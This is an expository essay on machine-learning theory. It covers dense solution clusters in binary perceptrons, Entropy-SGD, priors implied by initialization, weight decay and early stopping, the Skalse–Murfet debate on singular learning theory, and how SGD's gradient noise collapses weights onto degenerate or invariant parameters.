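The binary perceptron is the simplest network in which typical solutions differ sharply from those an algorithm can reach. It has N weights, each +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of the weighted sum of its inputs. The storage problem is to find weights that give the right labels to αN random inputs with random labels. No solution can generalise, because there is no rule to learn, so the problem isolates the question of which solutions an algorithm can reach.

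Any one setting of the weights gets each label right with probability ½. The average number of solutions is therefore 2^N · 2^(−αN), and solutions almost never exist when α exceeds 1. The true limit is lower, and Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard calculated in 1989 that it is α ≈ 0.833, using the non-rigorous replica method from physics. Jian Ding and Nike Sun later proved that solutions exist with positive probability below this value, assuming a numerical condition on an explicit function.

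Below the limit there are exponentially many solutions, but typical ones are isolated. Haiping Huang and Yoshiyuki Kabashima calculated in 2014 that one must flip a number of weights proportional to N to get from a typical solution to another. Changing only a few weights always raises the error above zero, so no sequence of improving steps leads to such a solution. Simulated annealing, which samples posteriors at gradually lower temperatures, gets stuck at nonzero error in large problems.

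Yet message-passing methods, and even a simplified version that adjusts hidden integer counters one example at a time, solve problems with many thousands of weights at α around 0.7. These algorithms can't be finding typical solutions.

### Counting neighbours

Carlo Baldassi, Riccardo Zecchina and colleagues found what these algorithms reach in *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015). The usual calculation counts every solution once. They instead weighted each setting w by the number of solutions near it. Let 𝒩(w, d) be the number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction d of the weights. The local entropy is log 𝒩(w, d) divided by N, and the new distribution gives w a probability proportional to

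𝒩(w, d)^y = exp(y · N · local entropy)

At y = 0, neighbouring solutions don't affect the distribution, and isolated solutions dominate. As y grows, the distribution shifts to settings with many solutions around them, even if such settings are rare. When y is a whole number, 𝒩(w, d)^y is the number of ways to place y solutions, one for each of y copies of the network, at distance d from a common centre w. The replica method can handle coupled copies, so the calculation is feasible, though again not rigorous.

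The calculation revealed dense clusters of solutions. With 1,000 weights, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to flip ten of them. None of them turns a typical solution into another solution, but near the centre of a dense cluster the number that do give another solution is close to the maximum on the calculation's logarithmic scale. The clusters persist up to α of about 0.77, not far below the limit of 0.833. The solutions that the simple algorithms found had many other solutions nearby, as the calculation predicts. In a related problem, another binary perceptron supplies the labels, so there is a rule to learn. Solutions in the dense regions also generalised better than typical ones in that problem.

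Baldassi and colleagues turned the calculation into a training method in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks* (2016). Several copies of a network each lower their own loss while a spring-like force pulls them toward a common centre. Copies close to an isolated solution, but not at it, would have high loss, so the group avoids such solutions. The method worked with random-walk searches, message passing and gradient descent.

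### Entropy-SGD

Entropy-SGD applies the same idea to ordinary networks with continuous weights. Pratik Chaudhari, Zecchina and colleagues introduced it in *Entropy-SGD* (2016). Instead of the loss f(w), it maximises a smoothed local entropy

S(w) = log ∫ exp(−f(w′) − (γ/2)‖w − w′‖²) dw′

The integral is large when many weights w′ near w have low loss, and γ sets how near they must be. Lau and colleagues later sampled from the same kind of density as the integrand to estimate the local learning coefficient.

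The local entropy S is higher at flatter minima, as an example with one weight shows. If f(w) = ½aw², the local entropy at the minimum is ½ log(2π/(a + γ)). With γ = 1, it is about 1.96 higher for a minimum of curvature 1 than for one of curvature 100. These differences add up over many directions, so two solutions of equal loss can have very different local entropies. A higher local entropy need not mean a lower λ, because λ does not depend on steepness, so whether Entropy-SGD lowers λ has to be measured.

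The gradient of S has a convenient form:

∇S(w) = −γ (w − ⟨w′⟩)

Here ⟨w′⟩ is the average of w′ under the density inside the integral. The algorithm estimates this average with a short run of SGLD around the current weights, moves the weights toward it, and repeats. Each outer step therefore takes as much computation as several ordinary steps. On image classifiers, its test error was about the same as that of well-tuned SGD. This may be because flat regions matter little for these networks, or because SGD already finds them.

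### What mathematicians have proved

The rigorous work mostly concerns a symmetric version of the binary perceptron, which requires each weighted sum, divided by √N, to lie between −κ and κ. Emmanuel Abbe, Shuangping Li and Allan Sly proved in 2021, as did Will Perkins and Changji Xu, that almost all its solutions are isolated at every α below the limit, even when there are very few constraints. So the physicists' picture of typical solutions is right in this model.

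In *Binary Perceptron: Efficient Algorithms Can Find Solutions in a Rare Well-Connected Cluster* (2022), Abbe, Li and Sly proved that at low α, both the symmetric and the original binary perceptron have a connected cluster of solutions that spans almost the whole space of weights but contains a vanishing share of all solutions. They also proved that an efficient algorithm finds solutions in this cluster with high probability.

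But they also proved that large clusters exist in the symmetric model close to the limit, where no known efficient algorithm works, so the existence of a cluster can't fully explain why some problems are easy. David Gamarnik, Eren Kızıldağ, Perkins and Xu looked for a better explanation in *Algorithms and Barriers in the Symmetric Binary Perceptron Model* (2022). They proved that above a certain α, there are no groups of several solutions whose mutual distances all lie in a particular range, even if the solutions come from slightly different versions of the problem. A stable algorithm, whose answer changes little when the data change little, would have to produce such a group at some point as the data change, so no stable algorithm can succeed above that α.

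The thresholds are far apart when κ is small. For κ = 0.01, solutions exist up to α ≈ 0.14. Ignoring constants, the forbidden range appears at around κ² log₂(1/κ), or 0.0007, and the best known efficient algorithms work up to about κ², or 0.0001. It is not known whether efficient algorithms can find solutions between the last two values.

### Which free energy do dense clusters refute?

Suppose a binary perceptron with 1,000 weights has 2⁴⁰⁰ isolated solutions and one cluster of 2³⁰⁰ solutions. These numbers are invented, but the proportions are of the right kind. The region around the cluster has a free energy of −300 log 2, or about −208, while the region around each isolated solution has a free energy of zero. A rule that picks the region with the lowest free energy therefore picks the cluster. But the full posterior gives the cluster only about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the probability, because there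 are so many isolated solutions.

Dense clusters therefore refute the sampling claim for this model, because an algorithm that reaches one ends up where a posterior sample would almost never land, at any temperature. They still support the comparison between individual regions, since local entropy is minus a region's free energy per weight and the successful algorithms find solutions with high local entropy. But the region with the lowest free energy need not hold most of the posterior, because other regions can be numerous enough to outweigh it together.

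Watanabe's asymptotics can leave out the number of competing regions because the free energy formula holds the model fixed while n grows. The number of regions then stays fixed too, and affects only the bounded remainder. In the perceptron, the number of weights grows in proportion to the number of examples, and the number of regions grows exponentially with both. Its logarithm is of the same order as nLₙ, the term that measures fit, and larger than λ log n if λ stays small. Networks with more weights than examples are not obviously closer to the first case than to the second. The endpoint claim needs a reason to think that the number of regions doesn't matter for these networks, or that it doesn't affect SGD.

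### Continuous weights

The most extreme case cannot occur with continuous weights, because a single setting of the weights has no volume. A solution's share of the posterior instead depends on how far the weights can move from it while the loss stays low. In a binary network, a solution with no other solutions nearby still counts as one full setting, however fragile it is. With continuous weights, the more fragile a solution is, the smaller its volume, and that volume can be arbitrarily small. Fragile solutions can still dominate the posterior, but only if there are enough of them to make up for their small volumes.

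Isolated solutions can't dominate in the one-layer perceptron with continuous weights, because all its solutions form one connected region. If two weight vectors both classify every example correctly, so does every weighted average of them. Solutions exist up to α = 2, and simple algorithms find them. The isolation and clustering in the binary version come from the restriction on the weights, not from the data.

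With hidden layers, the solutions no longer form such a region. Baldassi, Pittorino and Zecchina (2020), in *Shaping the Learning Landscape in Neural Networks around Wide Flat Minima*, studied simple two-layer networks with continuous weights and random labels. They calculated that a few very wide minima exist alongside many narrower ones, and that minimising the cross-entropy loss leads toward the wide ones. They also calculated that some other networks have no wide minima. The picture from networks with binary weights therefore carries over in part, at least for random data, but nobody has shown how much typical and reachable solutions differ in a network of practical size.

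This distinction matters for the results of Pakman and colleagues, whose networks had binary weights. Their method counts an isolated setting of the weights the same as one inside a cluster, whereas training through continuous copies may favour settings whose loss stays low when a few weights change sign. This could explain part of the gap in their table between random and trained networks, in which case the gap would be smaller in ordinary networks. It can't explain all of it, because Peleg and Hein also found a gap using continuous weights.

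## What takes the place of the prior in a network trained by gradient descent?

Measuring a volume of weights requires a density over parameter space, and in Bayesian inference that density is the prior. SGD has no explicit prior, but the random initialization, the penalty often placed on large weights, the stopping time, and the architecture can each partly take the place of one.

### The prior in the free energy

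The leading terms of the free energy formula, which involve the loss, λ log n and log log n, do not contain the prior, provided it is positive around the solution. The prior affects only the bounded remainder, but that can still be large. Take one weight with excess loss ½(w − w₀)² and a Gaussian prior centred on zero with standard deviation s. For large n, the free energy beyond the cost of fit is

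½ log n + log s + w₀²/(2s²)

Raising s from 1 to 10 adds 2.3, the same amount as multiplying the number of examples by a hundred. The last term depends on where the solution lies. With s = 1, a weight that must equal 3 adds 4.5. If one solution needs a thousand weights at 3 and another has them at 0, this term alone makes the first solution's free energy 4,500 higher. At a million examples log n is 13.8, so the first solution would need a λ lower by about 326 to make up the difference. The prior becomes negligible only when n is large compared with terms like these, and real datasets may not be that large.

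### Starting weights as an exact prior

In a linear model the distribution of starting weights can be the prior exactly, as the model with output w₁ + w₂ showed. Suppose both weights start as standard normal draws and the target is 2, with loss ½(w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Every step moves both weights equally, so a run that starts at (0.5, −0.3) ends at (1.4, 0.6). In general, if d is the starting difference w₁ − w₂, the run ends at

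w₁ = 1 + d/2, w₂ = 1 − d/2

Since d has variance 2, the trained w₁ has mean 1 and variance ½. Conditioning the starting distribution on w₁ + w₂ = 2 by Bayes' rule gives the same distribution, so each training run produces one exact draw from the posterior.

This procedure is called sample-then-optimise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) restates the general result of Matthews and colleagues, which covers linear regression with more weights than examples and no noise in the targets. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) expresses the posterior sample as the prior draw plus a correction. In the two-weight run, the correction is 0.9 for each weight. A practical run gives only an approximate sample (*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, 2022).

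All the randomness here comes from the initial weights. If every run began at (0, 0), every run would end at (1, 1), the posterior mean. In the Langevin picture, by contrast, noise during training spreads the weights out, and the starting point eventually stops mattering.

The match also depends on how training moves the weights. Suppose w₁ has four times the learning rate of w₂. Each step then moves the weights along (4, 1), and the trained weights have means 1.6 and 0.4 and variance 0.68 each. This differs from the posterior for the standard normal prior. If the starting variance of w₁ is also made four times larger, the trained weights exactly match the posterior for that new prior. In this model, an exact match requires starting variances proportional to the learning rates.

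### Training every layer of a wide network

Very wide networks behave like linear models during training, but their random starting weights do not act as a prior the way a linear model's can. Lee and colleagues showed why. *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) explains their result and proposes a fix.

Two functions of pairs of inputs, called kernels, are involved. K gives the covariance of the network's outputs at random starting weights, and Θ, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much a training step on one input changes the output at another. Let f₀ be the starting function, X the training inputs and Y their targets. For squared-error loss, infinite width and very small steps, training ends at

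f(x) = f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ (f₀(X) − Y)

A posterior draw has the same form with K in place of Θ. The two distributions agree only if the kernels are multiples of each other, and they aren't when every layer is trained. He and colleagues trace the difference to the earlier layers, because the last layer contributes exactly K to Θ and the earlier layers contribute the rest. Training the earlier layers therefore changes the function in ways that have no matching variance at initialization. The two-weight model with unequal learning rates has the same mismatch.

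Training only the last layer removes the mismatch and gives an exact posterior sample, but leaves the earlier layers random. He and colleagues instead train all the layers, after adding a fixed random function with covariance Θ − K to each network. The starting function then has covariance Θ, and training gives a draw from the posterior whose prior has that covariance. Ordinary wide networks have the same average prediction as this posterior but vary less around it. He and colleagues prove that an ensemble of their modified networks makes more cautious predictions than an ordinary ensemble.

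So an ordinary wide network isn't an exact posterior sample even in this idealised limit. Still, in the function counts on handwritten digits, the posterior with covariance K gave probabilities close to the frequencies with which trained networks arrived at the same functions.

### Weight decay and early stopping

Weight decay adds a penalty (α/2)‖w‖² to the average training loss. Multiplying this penalty by the number of training examples, n, gives the negative logarithm of a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(nα) on each weight, up to a constant. With 50,000 examples and α = 0.0005, the variance is 0.04 and the standard deviation is 0.2.

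Unlike a Bayesian's prior, the prior implied by this penalty can depend on the number of examples. If α stays fixed while n grows, the implied prior gets narrower and its contribution grows in proportion to n, as the loss does, so it no longer belongs in the bounded remainder. For the cross-shaped example f(x) = abx with a true slope of zero, a fixed penalty makes the origin the only minimum. The penalised loss curves upward there in both directions, so its λ is 1 instead of ½. Keeping the prior fixed would require α to shrink as 1/n.

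Minimising a penalised loss also finds the posterior's peak, not a sample from it. If the target in the two-weight model has noise of variance one and the prior is standard normal, penalised training ends at (⅔, ⅔) from every start, whereas each weight has a posterior variance of ⅔. To get samples, one can modify standard weight decay by adding fresh noise to the target in each run and pulling the weights toward that run's random start instead of toward zero. Osband and colleagues proposed this method, according to He and colleagues. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) traces the method back to Papandreou and Yuille in 2010. It puts both the noise and the random start into the penalty, which can make the batch gradients less noisy.

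Early stopping has a similar effect to a penalty centred on the starting weights. If the loss has curvature a in some direction, t steps of gradient descent with learning rate η cover a fraction 1 − (1 − ηa)ᵗ of the distance from the start to the minimum, or about 1 − exp(−ηat). With a penalty (α/2)(w − w₀)², where w₀ is the starting weight, the weight covers a fraction a/(a + α). If α = 1/(ηt), the two fractions are nearly the same when a is much smaller or much larger than α. They differ somewhat in between, and at a = α early stopping covers about 63% of the distance and the penalty 50%.

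With η = 0.1, 10,000 steps and 50,000 examples, α is 0.001 and the implied prior variance, ηt/n, is 0.02. The weights have hardly moved in directions with curvature far below 0.001. This "prior" widens as training continues, so it depends on when training stops, which a Bayesian would treat as part of the computation. The spread of end points over random starts also differs from the posterior's. Stopped training multiplies the starting variance by exp(−2ηat), while the posterior for a unit prior and unit noise multiplies it by 1/(1 + na). In steep directions, the first factor is much closer to zero than the second.

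### What random weights compute

The same neutral-looking prior over weights can favor different functions in different architectures. If a line's slope is a single standard normal weight, it falls within 0.1 of zero about 8% of the time. If the slope is the product of two independent standard normal weights, it falls in that range about 22% of the time, although its variance is still one. The second architecture therefore favors small slopes more strongly.

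Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this kind of preference in networks with seven yes/no inputs and one yes/no output, for which there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded how often each function appeared. They measured each function's complexity K by how well the list of its 128 outputs compresses.

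When the standard deviation setting for the starting weights was 1, the probability of a function of complexity K fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ. The number of such functions grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so the two effects cancel, and random networks were about equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. With a setting of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that random networks mostly computed those.

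Mingard and colleagues then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random starts each. On simple targets, the networks with the larger starting weights made far more mistakes on the other 64, and they typically learned functions more complex than the target. On very complex targets, both kinds did badly. A learner that picked at random among all the functions fitting the data did no better than chance.

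Mingard and colleagues predicted the outcome without training any networks. They multiplied the random networks' probability of each complexity level by the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the data. The result tracked the complexities that trained networks reached, for both sizes of starting weights. This agreement is between distributions over complexity, which is a coarser test than counting individual functions. The prediction matters because the optimiser could otherwise be blamed for the outcome, since Peleg and Hein showed that large starting weights also hamper SGD.

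On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, larger starting weights again meant worse test accuracy, but Mingard and colleagues could not compute the likelihoods for networks of that size. They claim only to explain why large networks generalise at all. They think SGD's biases matter for how networks learn features, and probably for much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4.

Models other than neural networks also favor simple functions. Anyone who knows the architecture can specify a function by its region of weights, and a large region takes few bits to specify. Complex functions therefore can't occupy large regions in any model whose map from weights to functions is simple, such as polynomials. This upper limit on volume doesn't determine which simple functions get little volume. Networks seem to be unusual in giving little volume to so few useful simple functions, and nobody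 has derived that from the limit.

In the function counts, the free energy of a fitting function's region was minus the log of its prior probability. This does not depend on the number of examples, so in this case the whole preference for simple functions is in the constant term.

### Skalse's polynomial

Joar Skalse, a co-author of the function counts, turned this into an objection in the 2023 post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. How a Bayesian learner generalises depends on its prior and on its map from parameters to functions. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map. Skalse argues that they therefore cannot explain why networks generalise without additional facts about networks.

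Skalse's example is a model that learns polynomials of degree up to four using 15 weights. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single weight, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on up to the constant, which is a product of five. Both f(x) = 1 and f(x) = x⁴ fit the single data point x = 1, y = 1. The constant function is simpler, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lower λ because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged.

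Counting free directions doesn't give λ, so the example needs a correction. If the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients, each coefficient contributes ½ to λ, whether it is one weight or a product of five and whether its true value is zero or not. Every polynomial in the family therefore has λ = 5/2, the same as an ordinary quartic with five weights. The polynomials differ only in the multiplicity m, which is 11 for x⁴ and 7 for the constant. The posterior odds still favor x⁴ by a factor of order (log n)⁴, but this factor comes from the log log n term.

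A smaller model, f(x) = a³ + bx, illustrates his point with λ itself. The constant function 1 needs a = 1 and b = 0, and its λ is ½ + ½ = 1. The line f(x) = x needs a = 0 and b = 1. Near a = 0 the loss grows as a⁶, so a contributes only 1/6 and λ is 1/6 + ½ = ⅔. The constant function therefore has less low-loss volume than the line at fine tolerances. Even in a model that satisfies the theory's assumptions, as this one does, a low λ need not mean a simple function.

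Skalse's claim that the theory "abstracts away" from the map is too strong, though, because the learning coefficient λ depends on the map. That is why changing how the weights enter the polynomial changes the answer. But the theorems don't explain why a neural network's map should give simple functions a low λ.

### Murfet's reply

Daniel Murfet accepted in the comments that such models exist. He replied that λ measures how many more bits it takes to specify the weights as one demands a closer fit, and was never meant to measure a function's intrinsic simplicity. The number of extra bits depends on the model as well as the function. He also warned against reading the free energy formula as a preference for regions with a large prior volume, because that volume enters only at constant order.

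Murfet then split the puzzle of generalisation into two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than examples can generalise at all, when the classical penalty of (d/2) log n seems to rule this out. He thinks the theory comes close to answering this, apart from open issues that include finite samples and the gap between the posterior and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data, and he called the existing results "far from resolving" it.

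He did claim progress on the second part. If one draws a single set of weights from the posterior, its expected loss on new data is approximately

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the best weights nearby and ν, the singular fluctuation, reflects how much the fit to individual examples varies across the posterior. To explain why networks generalise, one would then have to explain why all three quantities are low for networks on natural data. Skalse agreed that this reduction was relevant and not trivial, but preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly.

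Skalse conceded that the polynomial was pathological and cherry-picked, and that in neural networks a low λ almost certainly does go with simplicity. He also expected the theory to help with sudden changes during training. Murfet conceded that some popular accounts had led readers to believe the theory explained why networks generalise, and that it was fair to criticise this. He now saw its value in the study of phase transitions and emerging structure. Skalse agreed with Murfet's statement of what remained unexplained, writing that he could not have described it better himself.

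Another commenter in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* suggested a possible version of the missing link. If a width-four network learns from data generated by a width-three network, the spare unit leaves weights free to vary, so λ is lower than it would be if the data required all four units. Skalse answered that this assumes the world resembles small networks. Madhow and Wang's theorem about random networks depends on the same kind of assumption.

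Skalse, the critic, and Murfet, the defender, disagreed most about SGD. Skalse dismissed the common complaint that networks aren't trained by Bayesian updating, because he considers SGD close to drawing at random from the weights that fit the data. Murfet suspected that the two differ more than Skalse thought. Skalse's own explanation of generalisation requires the difference to be small, and he thinks the puzzle of generalisation arises when data are scarce. In those cases, Peleg and Hein, and Pakman and colleagues, later found that trained networks did much better than networks drawn at random from those that fit the data.

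## How can gradient noise draw SGD toward degenerate parameters?

A common objection to applying singular learning theory to SGD is that nothing seems to pull SGD toward singular points. Critics accept that noise can knock SGD out of narrow basins, so it may end up in broad ones. But the theory's distinctive claim concerns points where sets of minimal loss cross, such as the centre of the cross in the example f(x) = abx. The posterior puts more probability near the centre because there is more low-loss volume there, but SGD does not add up volumes.

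Gradient noise can draw SGD toward degenerate parameters even though SGD doesn't sum over parameters as Bayesian learning does. Researchers have described this effect for noise that is equally strong everywhere, noise that vanishes on parts of parameter space, and noise in the labels. The pull matches the posterior's only when the noise is equally strong everywhere.

### Equal noise in a widening valley

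Larsson models SGD as a Langevin motion over a training loss V whose minimum is zero:

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB

Here β is one over the learning rate η, dB is random noise of equal strength in all directions, and one unit of time is 1/η² steps. For example, V = x⁴y² is zero on both axes. Away from the origin, V grows like y² near a point on the x-axis, so the learning coefficient λ is ½ there. Near a point on the y-axis, V grows like x⁴, so λ is ¼.

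Start a particle on the x-axis. Noise kicks it off the axis and the gradient pushes it back, so y jitters quickly while x barely changes. The density of y settles to a multiple of exp(−βx⁴y²), under which the average of βV is ½. The force along the axis is −4βx³y², or −4βV/x, and its average is therefore −2/x. The motion along the axis is approximately

dx = −(2/x) dt + √2 dB

The particle drifts toward the origin because the valley's walls get lower in that direction. Whenever gradient noise pushes it onto a wall, the downhill direction points partly toward the origin.

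The kicks alone would raise the average of x² by 2 per unit of time, and the drift lowers it by 4. A particle that starts at x = 1 therefore reaches the origin after half a unit of time on average, which is 500,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. On the y-axis, the average of βV is ¼ and the drift is −1/(2y), which is too weak to offset the kicks. The particle wanders along the y-axis and passes through the origin repeatedly. In the limit of small learning rates, it never goes back to the x-axis.

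For the cross x²y², the drift on each arm is −1/x. The average of x² then stays constant, but every path eventually reaches the centre and stops there. The centre has the same λ as the arms but a higher multiplicity m.

Larsson generalises this by dividing the zero-loss set into strata, pieces on which λ and m are constant, and deriving a random motion for each. Within the region he studies, a path that leaves a stratum can only enter a more singular one, meaning one with a lower λ, or with the same λ and a higher m. This suggests that the particle ends up in the most singular stratum it can reach without leaving the zero-loss set. Weight decay only adds a pull toward zero weights along each stratum.

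This is only a candidate for the limit, and it assumes an analytic loss and a fixed training set. Larsson has not rigorously joined the motions on different strata into one process. The method also doesn't extend directly to noise whose shape follows the Hessian, a case he calls particularly interesting. In a network that fits every example exactly, batch noise vanishes on the whole zero-loss set, and so would the drift. The result therefore describes SGLD better than plain SGD.

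Under equal noise, the pull matches the posterior's in strength and direction. At position x, the width of the low-loss valley is proportional to 1/x², so the logarithm of that width has slope −2/x. The drift is thus the posterior's preference for volume acting as a force, and the learning rate only sets the temperature. This preference is mild at a finite learning rate. Up to a constant factor, the odds of finding the particle near a stretch of the y-axis rather than a stretch of the x-axis grow as β^(1/4), which is about 5.6 at a learning rate of 0.001.

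### Parameters that SGD cannot leave

SGD's noise can vanish on parts of parameter space where the network still makes errors. In *Stochastic Collapse*, Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023) define an invariant set as a region that SGD cannot leave once inside, whatever the learning rate, batch size or choice of batches.

Suppose a hidden unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero, and its activation function is zero at zero. The unit always outputs zero, so its outgoing weights get no gradient. Its incoming weights and bias get none either, because its outgoing weights are zero. All of these parameters therefore stay at zero. Similarly, if two units in a layer have identical incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, every batch gives them identical gradients, so they stay identical. A fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units has 2,000 invariant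 sets of the first kind, one for each unit, and 999,000 of the second, one for each pair of units in the same layer.

Symmetry explains both cases. In *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning*, Ziyin (2023) proves that if reflecting the weights in a mirror leaves the loss on every example unchanged, the gradient at any point on the mirror lies within the mirror, so no step can leave it. For example, swapping a and b in f(x) = abx leaves the function unchanged, so SGD cannot leave the line a = b.

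The Fisher information matrix is singular on these mirrors, since moving the parameters in some directions does not change the predictions to first order. A network on a mirror behaves like a smaller network. But a mirror need not contain any minimum of the full loss, and λ is undefined at points that are not minima.

### Collapse onto a maximum

SGD that starts near an invariant set may still move away from it, depending on the noise. For example, suppose a single weight w has loss ½hw² on each batch, where the curvature h is 0.9 or −1.1 with equal probability. The average loss is −0.05w², which has a maximum at zero, so gradient descent on all the data moves away from zero at any learning rate.

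SGD multiplies w by 1 − ηh at each step, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.5, this factor is either 0.55 or 1.55. The product of the two values is about 0.85, so w shrinks in a typical run, reaching about 1/2,900 of its starting value after 100 steps. At a learning rate of 0.1, the factor is either 0.91 or 1.11. The product is then about 1.01, so w slowly grows.

At the higher learning rate, w shrinks toward zero in most runs, but its average over runs grows by 5% per step and reaches about 130 times its starting value after 100 steps, because a few runs draw the factor 1.55 unusually often. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) prove in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* that the average of log|1 − ηh| determines how typical runs behave. If it is negative, w converges to zero in probability. In this example, it is negative for learning rates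 between about 0.20 and 1.53. Larger batches average out the noise, and with batches of four, SGD moves away from zero at a learning rate of 0.5.

They also tested a network with one hidden unit, f = w₂w₁², on targets that were −1 or 2 equally often. The best output is ½, with a mean squared error of 2.25, while an output of zero has an error of 2.5. At a learning rate of 0.001, the runs ended at the best output. At 0.1, all 1,000 runs ended with both weights at zero. With enough data, the posterior would instead concentrate near the output ½. For 1,000 examples and noise of variance one, the likelihood is e¹²⁵ times higher at ½ than at zero.

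Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Type-II Saddles and Probabilistic Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared this kind of collapse with the usual idea that a larger learning rate moves SGD from sharp minima to flat ones. They trained a one-unit network on 100 noisy points. The loss had a sharp minimum (largest curvature 7.7), a flat minimum (largest curvature 3.0) and a saddle point at zero weights. As the learning rate rose, runs that started at either minimum jumped to the saddle point, and diverged at still higher rates. The saddle point generalised much better than the flat minimum and slightly worse than the sharp one.

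### A neuron with a weak signal

The same competition between signal and noise decides whether a network learns a weak pattern. Take a neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b. Its input is always 1 and its output is ab. The targets are y = s + noise, where s is the signal and the noise has variance σ². Near a = b = 0, a step on one example multiplies a + b by 1 + ηy and a − b by 1 − ηy. The criterion in *Type-II Saddles* then implies that both shrink to zero when

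s < ησ²/(2B)

approximately, for small learning rates. With η = 0.1, σ = 1 and single-example batches (B = 1), SGD does not learn signals below about 0.05.

Chen, Kunin and colleagues derive the same threshold in continuous time for a single neuron with noisy labels, and for two-layer linear networks under simplifying assumptions that let each pattern in the data evolve like a separate neuron. Above the threshold, the noise still shrinks what the network learns. The long-run average of ab is s − ησ²/2 when B = 1, so a signal of 0.5 becomes 0.45. In this model, weight decay of strength 0.05 would shrink it by the same amount. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (2026) also analyses collapse in continuous time, but its experiments use ordinary SGD, which has the same invariant sets.

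Both SGD and the posterior sometimes favour a simpler network that fits the data worse, the posterior when data are scarce and SGD when η/B is large. Suppose the best signal is 0.04. The likelihood favours it over zero by a factor of e⁸, or about 3,000, with 10,000 examples, and by e⁸⁰⁰ with a million. At the settings above, SGD collapses to zero in both cases, because its threshold does not depend on the number of examples. With batches of ten, the threshold falls to 0.005 and SGD learns the signal.

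No posterior, even a tempered one, changes with the learning rate in this way. Below the threshold, the long-run distribution of SGD puts all its probability on the point a = b = 0, whereas a posterior with a smooth prior gives any single point zero probability at every temperature.

The argument relies on two weights multiplying each other. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* finds that, as the strength w of a pattern shrinks, the variance of the noise acting on it falls as w^(4(L−1)/L) in a network with L layers, which is w² for two layers and w³ for four. With two layers, signal and noise weaken at the same rate near zero, so their ratio determines the outcome. With more layers, the noise weakens faster, so the signal exceeds it close to zero but is so weak there that the pattern grows very slowly.

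### Why a long stay at a high learning rate matters

Collapse may also explain why keeping the learning rate high for a long time can help after it is reduced. In the one-weight example, 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.5 shrink the weight by a factor of about 2,900. If the learning rate then drops to 0.1, the weight needs about 1,600 steps to recover. A weight that spent longer at the high rate is closer to zero when the rate drops and takes longer to recover, so training may end before it does.

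Chen, Kunin and colleagues tested this on linear networks with 64 inputs and 64 outputs. The data came from a network with eight patterns of strength 0.5 to 1, plus noise. They trained the networks at a learning rate of 3.0 for 50,000 steps, then at 0.3 for another 10,000. The test error, averaged over 256 runs, was lower with more gradient noise. After the learning rate dropped, the networks learned the strong patterns but had no time to learn many weak ones, which mostly reflected noise in the training data.

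They then trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 and a ResNet, at a learning rate of 0.1 and reduced the rate to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had levelled off by 10,000 steps. The longer a network had trained at the high rate, the fewer independent units it had when the rate dropped, and the higher its final test accuracy.

### How strong is the evidence in large networks?

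To count independent units, Chen, Kunin and colleagues left out units whose incoming and outgoing weights were below 10% of the largest norm in the layer. They treated two units as identical if the distance between their weights was below 10% of their norms. VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10 for 100,000 steps, had large clusters of nearly identical units in several layers. So did ResNet-18, trained for a million steps on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent units. In VGG-16, the share of independent units fell sharply where the layers widen from 256 to 512 channels, so training left much of the extra capacity unused.

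Every run in these experiments also used weight decay of 0.0005, so they don't isolate the effect of gradient noise. Ziyin proves that weight decay pulls parameters toward the same symmetric sets, and that above some finite strength all minima of the penalised loss lie on them. The effect of weight decay also depends on the learning rate. Over 100,000 steps without momentum, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by a factor of about 150 at a learning rate of 0.1, but only 1.6 at 0.01. Momentum increases the shrinkage in both cases.

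Batch size gives a cleaner test, since it changes the noise without changing weight decay. Chen, Kunin and colleagues found that it affects the number of independent units in a complex way, whereas the simple theory suggests that the number should fall steadily as batches get smaller. Their other test, which supports the theory better, kept the learning rate fixed and gave a share of the examples in each batch wrong labels. More wrong labels produced more collapse. Wrong labels also weaken the average signal, which the theory predicts will cause collapse too.

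Ziyin and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in a ResNet-18 with 11 million weights. They trained it on CIFAR-10 without momentum, in batches of 32, and varied the learning rate and the share of wrong labels. Both affected how many weights in the large layers ended up near zero, and larger batches made collapse harder. When the labels were very noisy, the networks generalised best close to the boundary where collapse began.

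In simpler models, gradient noise can draw SGD toward degenerate parameters even without weight decay. Ziyin found that a large learning rate alone led SGD to sparse or low-rank solutions in linear regression with products of weights and in matrix factorisation. The effect disappeared when he removed the symmetry from the model. It is unknown how much of a large trained network's simplicity comes from this mechanism.

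### Drift along a curve of minima

Label noise can also move SGD among parameters that fit the data equally well. If the earlier neuron with output ab now has a target of 1, every point on the curve ab = 1 fits perfectly. The curvature of the loss across the curve is a² + b², which is smallest at a = b = 1, where it equals 2.

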